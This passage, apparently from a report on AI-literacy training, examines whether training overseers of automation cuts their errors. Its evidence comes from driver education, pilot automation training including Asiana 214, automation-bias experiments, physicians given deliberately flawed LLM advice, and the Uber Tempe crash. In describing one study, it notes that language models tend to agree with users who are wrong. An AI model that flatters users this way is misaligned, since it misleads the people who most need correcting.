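These trials compared formal teaching with informal teaching, because students without a course still had to learn somehow and pass the state's test. The trials therefore do not show that licence tests are useless. They also mostly concerned teenagers learning to drive from scratch, which is a much broader task than learning where one system fails.

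### How a course can teach people and still not prevent crashes

Earlier licensing is the best-documented explanation for the extra crashes. In DeKalb County, 87% of students with a course soon got a licence, compared with 84.3% of those without. Dividing the number of students who crashed by the number with a licence gives nearly the same figure for both groups, 31.5% and 31.7%. This suggests that the extra licences could account for the extra crashes, though the check is rough because the researchers counted licences over a shorter period than crashes.

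The New Zealand course had a larger effect on timing. Young men who took it got their licence after an average of 111 days instead of 300, and young women after 105 days instead of 415. A 16-year-old who drives slightly better but starts six months sooner may well have more crashes by 18.

In 1993, Louisiana began requiring 15-year-olds to take a 26-hour course, which cost several hundred dollars, before getting a licence. Williams and colleagues report that about a third fewer 15-year-olds got a licence, and that crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11–20%. Crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose, so the course seems to have prevented crashes mainly by discouraging 15-year-olds from getting a licence.

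Greater confidence is another possible explanation. *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training* (Farmer and Wells, 2015) cites a review of eight advanced car control courses. Drivers got better at handling the car but did not crash less, and some evidence suggested that the training made young drivers overconfident. Someone who has practised recovering from a skid may be more willing to drive fast in the rain.

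Farmer and Wells tested a course designed to avoid that problem. Students lost control of a car at low speed and learned how little they could do about it. Farmer and Wells randomly chose 1,481 newly trained teenage drivers in Maryland and offered them the 90-minute lesson free. Only 234 completed it. The group offered the lesson had 8.7 crashes per 100,000 days, compared with 8.6 for the group that was not.

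Because so few students took the lesson, it could have helped them without changing the average for the whole group. Students who accepted the offer had 6.7 crashes per 100,000 days, about a quarter fewer than the 9.1 among those who turned it down. A less careful study would have treated this difference as a clear success, but teenagers who accept an extra safety lesson are probably more careful to begin with, and the 6.7 is based on just 12 crashes. Early studies of driver education often made this kind of comparison, which is partly why so many of them found that driver education worked.

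Roberts and Kwan did not count driving skill as an outcome because they could not be certain that more skill means fewer crashes. Most research on training for driver assistance would not meet this strict standard.

### Limiting exposure and testing a skill

*Graduated licensing*, which lets new drivers take on risk in stages, has a better record. Drivers typically start by driving only with a supervising adult, then drive alone with limits on late-night trips and passengers, and get a full licence after a period without crashes or offences. NHTSA's *A Fresh Look at the State of Driver Education in America* reports that multiple studies have found fewer crashes among 16- and 17-year-olds under such systems.

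Graduated licensing works at least partly by keeping inexperienced drivers out of dangerous situations, which does not depend on them remembering a lesson. A course can do harm when it replaces some of these restrictions. Some places let teenagers who complete driver education skip part of the restricted period, and Farmer and Wells cite research finding that this increased crash rates.

Britain's hazard perception test is the better model for a test of supervision. Since 2002, learners have had to watch video clips of traffic and click when they see a hazard developing, scoring more points the sooner they respond. A review by TRL, a British transport research organisation, concluded that education and training have little or no direct effect on new drivers' collision risk, except for training in the mental skills of hazard perception. TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* adds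 that scores on official hazard perception tests are related to safety outcomes.

That relationship doesn't prove that the test makes anyone safer, since people who score well might have driven safely anyway. Such tests can also be unreliable. Scores on an early version in the Australian state of Victoria were related to new drivers' involvement in serious crashes, but the test was so short that the same person could get quite different results on different days. Still, having to spot hazards to pass gives learners a reason to practise spotting them, which a test of memorised facts does not.

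A licensing body could adapt the test to driver assistance by showing candidates clips of a car steering itself and asking them to respond when they would take over. DeGuzman's online study used similar clips, and the test would likewise have to count unnecessary takeovers.

Denmark is the main case where a compulsory course itself seems to have worked. In 1986 it introduced a programme that combined classroom lessons with defensive driving and progressively harder road practice. Williams and colleagues report that crashes fell by 35% among the drivers it affected and by 17% among 25- to 54-year-olds, whom it did not affect. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the programme cut crashes by about 22%. But this was not a randomised trial, and other changes may have affected young drivers more than older ones.

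A planned randomised trial of 999 learners in Pennsylvania may provide better evidence. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training for reducing crash* describes the trial, which will compare professional lessons in a car, online hazard training, and an online safety course unrelated to hazards. It will follow the learners for six months after they get their licences.

### A test taken once

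Even a good test reaches drivers slowly if only new drivers have to take it. If people drive for 50 years on average, about 2% of drivers are new in any year. Ten years after a country added driver assistance to its test, only about a fifth of its drivers would have been tested on it. Those drivers would mostly be young, whereas most of the Super Cruise owners in IIHS's survey were over 50 and had probably been licensed before such systems existed.

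Under the EU directive, a car licence normally lasts 15 years, and renewing it involves checks on the driver's health but not their knowledge. The directive's preamble says that refresher courses can improve road safety and give experienced drivers practice with new technology, but it only encourages member states to promote them. Cochrane's review offers little support for the safety claim, although a lesson on technology that drivers have never used might work better than a general driving course.

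The system may also change after the test. Tesla's 2023 recall update changed Autopilot's alerts and controls, so some of what a driver had learned about them would have been wrong afterward. Licensing can teach principles that survive updates, such as the driver's duty to keep watching the road, but it can't keep up with changes in which obstacles a particular model brakes for. Airlines deal with this problem by testing pilots repeatedly, but doing the same for hundreds of millions of drivers would be very expensive.

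### Certificates in AI literacy

AI-literacy certificates are optional, but a cautious employer may well buy them. Most would resemble the driving theory test, because they show that someone could answer questions on the day. A recruiter certified in January may be reviewing the rankings of a substantially different model by June. An employer could tie the certificate to a version of the system and retest recruiters when the vendor changes it.

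The licensing trials suggest a less obvious danger, that certificates may encourage employers to use AI more or check it less. Suppose a course leads recruiters to miss 10% fewer of the system's errors, and the employer, reassured, puts 20% more applications through the system. If nothing else changes, missed errors rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). The course would look good in a study that counted missed errors per application, but more applicants would suffer from one. Whether that is worse overall depends on how the extra applications would have fared without the system.

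An employer might also stop having a second person check rejections once everyone has a certificate, much as some places let teenagers with a course certificate leave graduated licensing early. Making the extra checks depend on performance would be safer. New recruiters could start with a colleague reviewing their decisions, and work alone once they had caught enough planted errors without rejecting too many correct rankings. Employers can do this better than licensing authorities because they decide what each person works on and can see the results.

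## Airline pilots and automation training

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades. They receive far more training for it than drivers do, and airlines keep testing them throughout their careers. Their record is therefore a rough estimate of the most that training can achieve. If airline pilots still make an error despite this training, a short course is unlikely to eliminate it among other overseers.

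### How airlines train pilots

US rules generally require 1,500 hours of flying before someone can become an airline pilot. Pilots must then qualify on each type of aircraft they fly, through lessons and simulator sessions in which instructors stage failures too dangerous to practise in the air. They also return for regular checks, which European rules generally require every six months.

Even an experienced captain needs months to change aircraft. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) describes how a captain with 9,684 flight hours moved to the Boeing 777 at Asiana Airlines, a South Korean carrier. He started training in March 2013 and finished the classroom and simulator work by the end of May. In June he began carrying passengers with an instructor beside him, which South Korean rules required for 20 flights and 60 hours.

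Airliners also have a second pilot. The *pilot flying* controls the aircraft, while the *pilot monitoring* checks the instruments and the other pilot's actions. To help with this checking, a pilot who changes the automation's settings must say so aloud in a standard call-out. Crews learn *crew resource management*, which teaches them to draw on each other's opinions and abilities. According to Shively, Lachter and colleagues, it began as a response to airline accidents in which the crew was at fault.

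### Testing a second person and a warning about bias

The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues tested whether adding a second person or training people about automation bias reduces errors. Most of the data come from students, whom Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

In one experiment, 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while watching a map and several gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

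Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it, who had to watch for everything themselves, missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7, because the aid was usually right.

Skitka then gave a similar aid to 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Their training came in three versions, which had different effects on how often they followed wrong instructions:

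| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to over-rely on such aids | 2.59 |

Teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission by about a third compared with the usual training. This gives some support to the AI Act's emphasis on awareness, although students who received the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made no difference.

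None of the training reduced errors of omission. On average, students missed 1.85 (31%) of the six events that the aid did not announce. This makes sense because a trained person can check a wrong instruction, but without an alert they catch the event only if they are already looking at the right gauge.

Skitka et al. (2000) report in *Automation bias and errors* that adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. If two people watched independently and each missed 31% of events, only about 10% of events would be missed by both, so pairs should have done much better. But the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, and people sometimes make less effort when they share a job. The participants were students, who lack a professional crew's practice in working together.

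However, Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem when NASA tested two-person crews of professional pilots in a simulator. That study had no solo pilots, so it can't show how much the second pilot helped.

In another simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of highly computerised aircraft opportunities to make both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots check more, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. If the first explanation is right, pilots have to feel accountable themselves, and it is harder for a course to produce that feeling than to teach knowledge.

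An employer might likewise ask a second recruiter to review an AI's ranking of job applicants. If both recruiters start from the ranking, they may well overlook the same CV that the AI misread. The second recruiter would probably add more by judging a sample of CVs before seeing the AI's ranking.

### Attention and skill in automated cockpits

Airlines' checks have not stopped pilots' attention from lapsing. An analysis of incident reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, cited by Gouraud and colleagues, found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of the incidents where investigators suspected over-reliance on automation. That figure doesn't show how common such failures are on ordinary flights. In Casner and Schooler's simulator study, pilots whose minds had wandered were more likely to forget to make required reports to air traffic control.

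NASA's Steve Casner and colleagues also tested whether pilots lose their skills when automation does most of the flying. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

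Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) describes the risk as a loss of the critical thinking that pilots need in unexpected situations. This refines Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use. A pilot may remember how to handle the controls but have lost the habit of working out what the aircraft should do next. Overseeing AI depends mostly on that kind of thinking, so an employer might benefit from having recruiters assess some applicants without AI.

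Results are more encouraging for failures that pilots rehearse. In a 2013 experiment, Casner and colleagues presented 18 airline pilots with three emergencies that their regular training covers. When the emergencies arose as they did in training, the pilots responded appropriately and their responses varied little from one another. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely.

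The experiment had no unpractised pilots for comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if practice had produced the good responses. It also suggests that pilots had learned to respond to failures better than they had learned to recognise them. Similarly, an employer that always planted the same error in the same place would probably train recruiters to catch that error and little else.

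### What the FAA's 2013 review found

In 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a study that found weaknesses in how crews managed automation. A working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers updated the study in the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), using accident and incident reports, observations of normal flights, and interviews.

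The group found major improvements in the design of automation, in training and in how crews used it. But several problems remained after 17 years:

- Pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and could be reluctant to intervene.
- They still confused its *modes*, the settings that determine what the automation is trying to do.
- They sometimes lacked the knowledge or skill to manage the aircraft's path well.
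- They did not always follow standard procedures, partly because of workload and partly because skipping a step usually had no bad consequences.

Some of these findings could support more training. The group concluded that the time, methods and content of existing training might not be sufficient, and that some instructors might not be adequately prepared. It also found that pilots generally managed equipment malfunctions successfully, but was concerned about failures that no checklist fully covered. This fits the results of Casner's experiment with rehearsed emergencies.

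The group did not expect training to be enough, however. To reduce mode confusion, it recommended better training and procedures in the near term, and fewer, simpler modes with clearer feedback about mode changes in the longer term. Aircraft stay in service for decades, so training is often the only remedy available soon. An employer that has bought an AI system it can't redesign is in the same position.

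The group also recommended an equivalent of responsibility-focused training. It wanted each airline's policy to focus on managing the flight path rather than on the automation, and to stress that pilots are always responsible for the flight path.

### The autothrottle on Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214 approached San Francisco from Seoul in clear weather. The captain flying the plane had recently moved to the 777 and had completed eight supervised flights. The pilot monitoring was an instructor with 3,208 hours on the 777, but this was his first flight as an instructor. A third pilot watched from a seat behind them.

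The radio signal that guides aircraft down at the correct angle was out of service, so the trainee had to manage the descent largely by eye. He had never done this in a 777 outside the simulator, and later told investigators he had been "very stressed", according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013).

The aircraft was too high, so the trainee selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. Less than a minute earlier, he had entered 3,000 feet as the altitude to climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the automation started a climb.

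The trainee switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the *autothrottle*, which adjusts engine power, into a mode called "hold", in which it no longer controlled the aircraft's speed. The display showed the change, but none of the three pilots noticed. The trainee believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would maintain the speed he had set. The autothrottle feature that normally restored power when the aircraft flew too slowly did not work in hold mode.

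At 500 feet, the aircraft was at its intended speed of 137 knots, but it was slowing fast and descending too quickly, with the engines still at idle. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon such an approach, but they continued. When the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward, the speed had fallen to 114 knots, and the engines could not recover in time. The tail struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

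William Bramble, who helped lead the investigation, said the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the trainee took at least 24 (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*). He attributed the delay mainly to the pilots' mistaken belief that the autothrottle was controlling the speed. They were also busy, because their late descent left little time for several tasks. Fatigue probably made all of this worse.

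### The trainee's class had received a warning

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) traced the trainee's mistake to a "faulty mental model" of the automation. The trainee may already have had a lesson that could have corrected it. A ground instructor at Asiana told investigators that he had warned a class, including the trainee, about this exception in the automation's behavior, and UPI reports that two classmates remembered the warning. The trainee himself said that he was not so confident in his knowledge of the system and felt he should study more.

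He therefore seems to have been taught the lesson without it changing what he believed in the cockpit. He may have forgotten it, or he may never have connected a remark about "hold" with the situation he faced. His earlier supervised flights had all had radio guidance down to the runway, so he had not had to manage a descent like this one.

Other Asiana pilots and instructors misunderstood the autothrottle in similar ways, and FlightGlobal reports that 777 and 787 pilots elsewhere did too. Bramble also cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they did not feel fully comfortable with their aircraft's automation until they had used it on regular flights for about three months. They estimated that 42% of what they knew about it came from those flights rather than the classroom. Experience evidently fills gaps that formal training leaves, though a pilot may fly for years without encountering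 a rare exception.

A pilot who correctly understood "hold" would still have known only part of the system's logic. The cockpit had two *flight directors*, which display guidance on how to steer, and the crew switched them off and on during the approach. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling the speed and held it at 137 knots, which few pilots could be expected to work out while trying to land.

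The decision to continue at 500 feet is harder to blame on complexity, because the rule was simple and the crew had learned it. Yet Lacagnina quotes the NTSB as saying that pilots continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing. Most of those flights presumably end safely, and crews learn from each safe landing that the rule matters less than their training suggested.

### Training or design?

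The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists four probable causes, all failures by the crew: mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off the automatic speed control, monitoring the speed inadequately, and abandoning the landing too late. The first contributing factor involves both design and training, because Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had inadequately described complexities in the automation. Other contributing factors include poor training in visual approaches, poor supervision by the instructor, nonstandard communication, and fatigue.

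Asiana and Boeing disagreed about how to divide the blame. According to AIN (2014), Asiana told investigators that the automation's logic was inconsistent and that it gave "inadequate" warning that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining speed. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that after the findings came out, Boeing denied that the 777's automation had contributed to the accident and pointed to the aircraft's safety record. Asiana accepted the finding about complexity and said it had already carried out the training recommendations.

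The NTSB said that simpler design and better training could both help prevent such errors. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) includes seven recommendations to the FAA on automation and airspeed. Five were about training, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. The other two called for a review of how the 777's automation controls speed, and for warnings that would alert crews in time during a landing.

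In one of the five, the NTSB asked the FAA to gather experts and find out which methods of teaching automation work best. Airlines had been training pilots on automated systems for decades, but the NTSB evidently thought the question was still open.

Investigators also wanted pilots to fly by hand more often. Asiana's policy emphasised full use of the automation. The NTSB concluded that with more manual practice in the 777, the trainee would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. A pilot who is used to managing the speed can recognise that it is wrong whatever the cause, even without remembering how hold mode works. But Bramble described over-reliance itself as difficult to eliminate through practice and training.

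### The safety record

Fatal crashes like that of Flight 214 were rare. When the NTSB announced its findings in June 2014, no other passenger airline crash in the United States had killed anyone in the previous five years. The FAA working group wrote in 2013 that commercial aviation was the safest form of transport in the world and that its accident rate had never been lower.

The group found that pilots frequently deal with risks before these cause harm, and that the aviation system depends on their doing so. It also noted that very few data sources record these successes. As with drivers, accident reports therefore probably understate how well pilots' training works.

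But the group attributed the record to many things besides training, including better aircraft systems, crew and air traffic control procedures, and safety data collection. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) also credits automation with a significant contribution. These changes happened over the same decades, and there was no comparison group of airlines with untrained pilots, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from training. Low death tolls also depend on more than the pilots' performance, since 99% of the people on flight 214 survived after the crew lost control of the approach.

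### Is pilot training an upper bound?

Pilots are a reasonable benchmark for what training can achieve, but not a strict upper limit. They usually have more time to respond than drivers do. The Asiana crew had roughly a minute to notice that nothing was controlling their speed, while the drivers on Volvo's test track had about three seconds after the obstacle appeared. Drivers with the same amount of training would probably do worse in emergencies.

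Aircraft automation is also more complex than a typical driver-assistance system, and so harder to learn. It is much easier for a driver to remember that cruise control ignores stationary cars above a certain speed than for a pilot to predict how an autopilot, an autothrottle and two flight directors will interact. A modest course on a simple system could therefore leave fewer gaps in people's knowledge than years of training on a 777. Pilot training could probably improve too, given the weaknesses the FAA working group found in it.

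The comparison with pilots is more convincing for attention than for understanding. A simpler system is easier to understand, but watching it for hours is just as dull. Pilots have regular checks, a colleague beside them and their own lives at stake, and they still miss things when the automation gives no warning. An employer should therefore not expect a half-day course to make recruiters reliably notice when an AI has ranked a good applicant last without flagging it.

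## Trained professionals who oversee AI

The AI Act's training duties apply to people at work, whereas most of the evidence from cars is about private owners. Employers can choose, pay and retrain their overseers, and if that matters enough, the disappointing results with drivers may not apply to radiologists and recruiters.

### How overseers at work differ from drivers

Some of the differences favour the overseer and others favour the driver:

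| | Driver | Overseer at work | Who should do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Almost anyone with a licence | People the employer picks for their knowledge | Overseer |
| Paid attention | Unpaid, but could die in a crash | Paid to watch, but errors usually harm someone else | Unclear |
| Repeated training | Rare after the sale | The employer can repeat and test it | Overseer |
| Feedback on errors | Can often see the car drift or fail to slow | May never learn that a decision was wrong | Driver |
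| Time to decide | Seconds | Minutes or days | Overseer |
| Authority to override | Can always brake or steer | May need a manager's approval | Driver |
| Workload | One car | Perhaps hundreds of files | Driver |
| Pressure to agree | Little | Overriding takes time and may require a written reason | Driver |

The employer controls nearly all of these. Extra time, for example, helps only if the workload allows it. A recruiter with four hours to review 200 CVs has 72 seconds for each. The authority and support that Article 26(2) requires would help with the last three rows, if employers actually provide them.

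Selecting knowledgeable people seems to help, but only moderately. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the online participants 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions also made mistakes, but significantly fewer.

Experience with AI may help a little too. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had used AI before switched to a wrong suggestion in 32% of cases, compared with 40% for people who had not. They also switched less often when the AI was right and they were wrong (47% compared with 51%). So they were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but part of the difference came from a general reluctance to change their minds.

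Professionals also face pressures that drivers mostly don't. The registry entry for the trial *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* mentions valuing efficiency over thoroughness, fatigue on long shifts, and diffusion of responsibility, where people feel less responsible because others share the task.

### Physicians who received flawed advice

That trial is one of the closest tests so far of whether AI-literacy training protects professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who took part between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training, probably more than most employers would offer, on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

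Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the participants' groups then graded the answers, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

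| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3–19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0–26.6) |

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained errors, the average drop in those cases was about 28 points, because the overall figure also includes the other three cases.

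The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to bad advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. The trained physicians lost 14 points overall. That could mean the training halved the damage, if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, or that it had no effect, if they would also have lost 14.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it is unclear how much of the 14-point gap was due to automation bias. On the three flawed cases, the comparison group had good advice. A physician who spotted and ignored every wrong recommendation would have had to solve those cases alone, and might still have scored lower than a colleague who was shown the right answer.

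The study's conditions also differed from those in a hospital. The physicians had 12.5 minutes per case and no patient to examine or question, which probably made errors harder to catch. On the other hand, they had no other patients waiting, and they knew they were in a study.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, covers 60 physicians, but they had all received AI training as well, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. A trial that gave the same flawed output to trained and untrained professionals would be much more informative, but such trials are hard to find.

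### Being warned of failures and experiencing them

Some older laboratory experiments did compare people with different training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) studied how 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

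The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how many faults they had detected.

The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The first time it missed a fault, 80% of those who had only received the warning overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. By the second missed fault the gap had nearly closed (22% against 18%), presumably because the warning-only group had by then experienced a failure themselves.

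But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, and the two groups hardly differed. The training had taught them to look for faults the aid had missed, but not to doubt its diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the reverse pattern. Students who encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that failures might occur, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. People seem to learn which function of a system is unreliable and keep trusting the rest.

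A larger experiment had a more encouraging result. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students on a similar task. All had passed a test of finding faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them always to check the aid's diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave every student a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 who had already seen it fail (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine of the other 44 (20%).

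The effect lasted through sessions of up to two hours. Students who had seen the early failure kept checking more of the relevant information, although their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it went on working. Nobody tested them weeks later, when the lesson might have worn off.

Eleven students followed the wrong advice in the end, and five of them had looked at all the information that contradicted it. A record of which screens they had opened would have made these five look diligent, but most of them apparently had not taken in what they saw.

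A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is fair if "prevented" means eliminated, but a fall from 20% to 4.5% would still be very valuable in a hospital. Skitka's lesson on automation bias also cut errors of commission by about a third.

These experiments support planting errors for recruiters to find, as long as the errors cover every function of the system that matters.

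### Lessons about language models

Research on AI-literacy lessons has often used members of the public or students rather than professional overseers. For instance, *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) examines how such lessons affect how much laypeople rely on a machine-learning model. Lessons might work better on people who know the subject and can recognise a wrong answer, or worse on people who already have settled habits.

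*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) describes an experiment that tested a lesson about *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with a user who is wrong. Sixty people with little chatbot experience worked through four survival scenarios. In each one, they ranked their options on their own, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking.

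After two scenarios, everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned five general tips for writing prompts. The other learned more about sycophancy and five ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking the model for criticism and evidence.

The special lesson did not make the final rankings more accurate. The model was about as likely as before to repeat items that people had wrongly included, but it became much less likely to put them in exactly the same positions as the user had (odds ratio 0.26, 95% interval 0.09–0.73). This suggests that people had started to prompt the model differently, but not enough to get better answers. With 60 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

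The finding matters for overseers who discuss a case with a chatbot. If a physician types in a suspected diagnosis and asks for a second opinion, the chatbot may repeat the physician's diagnosis. In the same experiment, people who started with worse rankings received worse advice, so the model was least useful to those who most needed correcting.

A study in schools had a more favourable result. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. It recommends teaching practical habits as well as facts about AI, and measuring students' behaviour as well as their self-reports.

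That second recommendation is important because self-reports are easy to improve. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training, and 133 others were the control group. The first group reported higher AI literacy afterwards (55.2 against 51.4), but trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the higher reported literacy came with little extra scepticism.

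### Knowing about AI and judging one's own work

An overseer also needs to know when their own judgement is unreliable. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test with help from ChatGPT-4o. They averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 for people in an earlier study who had no AI. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly better than the people using it.

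They believed they had done much better, estimating 16.5 correct answers on average. They also had little sense of which answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones.

People who scored higher on a questionnaire about technical understanding of AI overestimated their results more. This is thin evidence that AI literacy makes people overconfident, though the finding has attracted attention for seeming to imply it. The correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The parts of the questionnaire on critical appraisal and practical use had no significant relationship with overestimation.

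The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who rate their own knowledge generously may rate their test results generously too. Fernandes and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second study, which paid its 452 participants for judging their own performance accurately, but neither study included any training. The results are a reason to check whether a technical course raises confidence faster than skill, but they don't show that it does.

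Medical students had similar trouble judging AI's influence on them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students with unchanged accuracy did, so they could tell that it had affected them but couldn't reliably tell whether it had helped.

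If people can't see their own errors, someone else has to show them. Uber had the equipment to do this for the people who supervised its test cars.

### The Uber operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test vehicles hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had designed the car to drive itself on mapped routes, but the system was still in development, so an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary. The operator was employed to do much the same task as a Level 2 driver.

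The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the operator's training in detail. Uber screened candidates' driving records, then trained them for at least three weeks. They had classroom lessons on company policy and learned the system's limitations. On a closed course, they practised responding to motorised dummies that stepped into the road as jaywalking pedestrians would. They had to pass a written test and a driving test, then worked with a mentor who decided whether they were ready.

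The operator had completed this programme and later refresher classes. She had driven the same route 73 times with the system in control, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017. The NTSB concluded that her knowledge of the system was not a factor in the crash.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could not stop within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had also designed it not to use emergency braking only to make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to brake in those cases.

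The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including 26.5 consecutive seconds on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time.

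Uber had taught the operator about this kind of hazard, and she had practised for it. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. She also knew that Uber prohibited phones. More instruction on any of these points would probably have made little difference unless it changed her habits.

### From two operators to one

When the operator in the Tempe crash began her training, Uber sent two people out in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had fitted a tablet that simplified the recording, and using one operator per car let it run more cars. The operator started working alone on 25 October.

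The NTSB found that the change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. It said the second person could spot a hazard and also reminded the driver of their responsibilities.

In the experiments with pairs of students, a second person did not reduce errors, which is some reason to doubt the first benefit. The second benefit is more convincing in this case, because a colleague in the next seat would have found it hard to miss someone watching television, even if they might have missed a pedestrian in the dark.

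If an employer drops its second reviewer in the same way, the remaining reviewer's certificate stays valid, although the job it certified has changed.

### Cameras that supervisors rarely checked

Each car had a camera pointed at the operator. Uber's managers could have used the recordings to find people who broke the phone rule, to check that operators kept their hands close to the wheel, and to coach them on staying attentive. Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely watched the recordings. Spot-checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of this operator before the crash.

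The recordings were useful when someone reviewed them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and gave the other nine remedial training, although its own policy called for dismissal. Remedial training is a weak response to an operator who knew the rule and expected not to get caught.

The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

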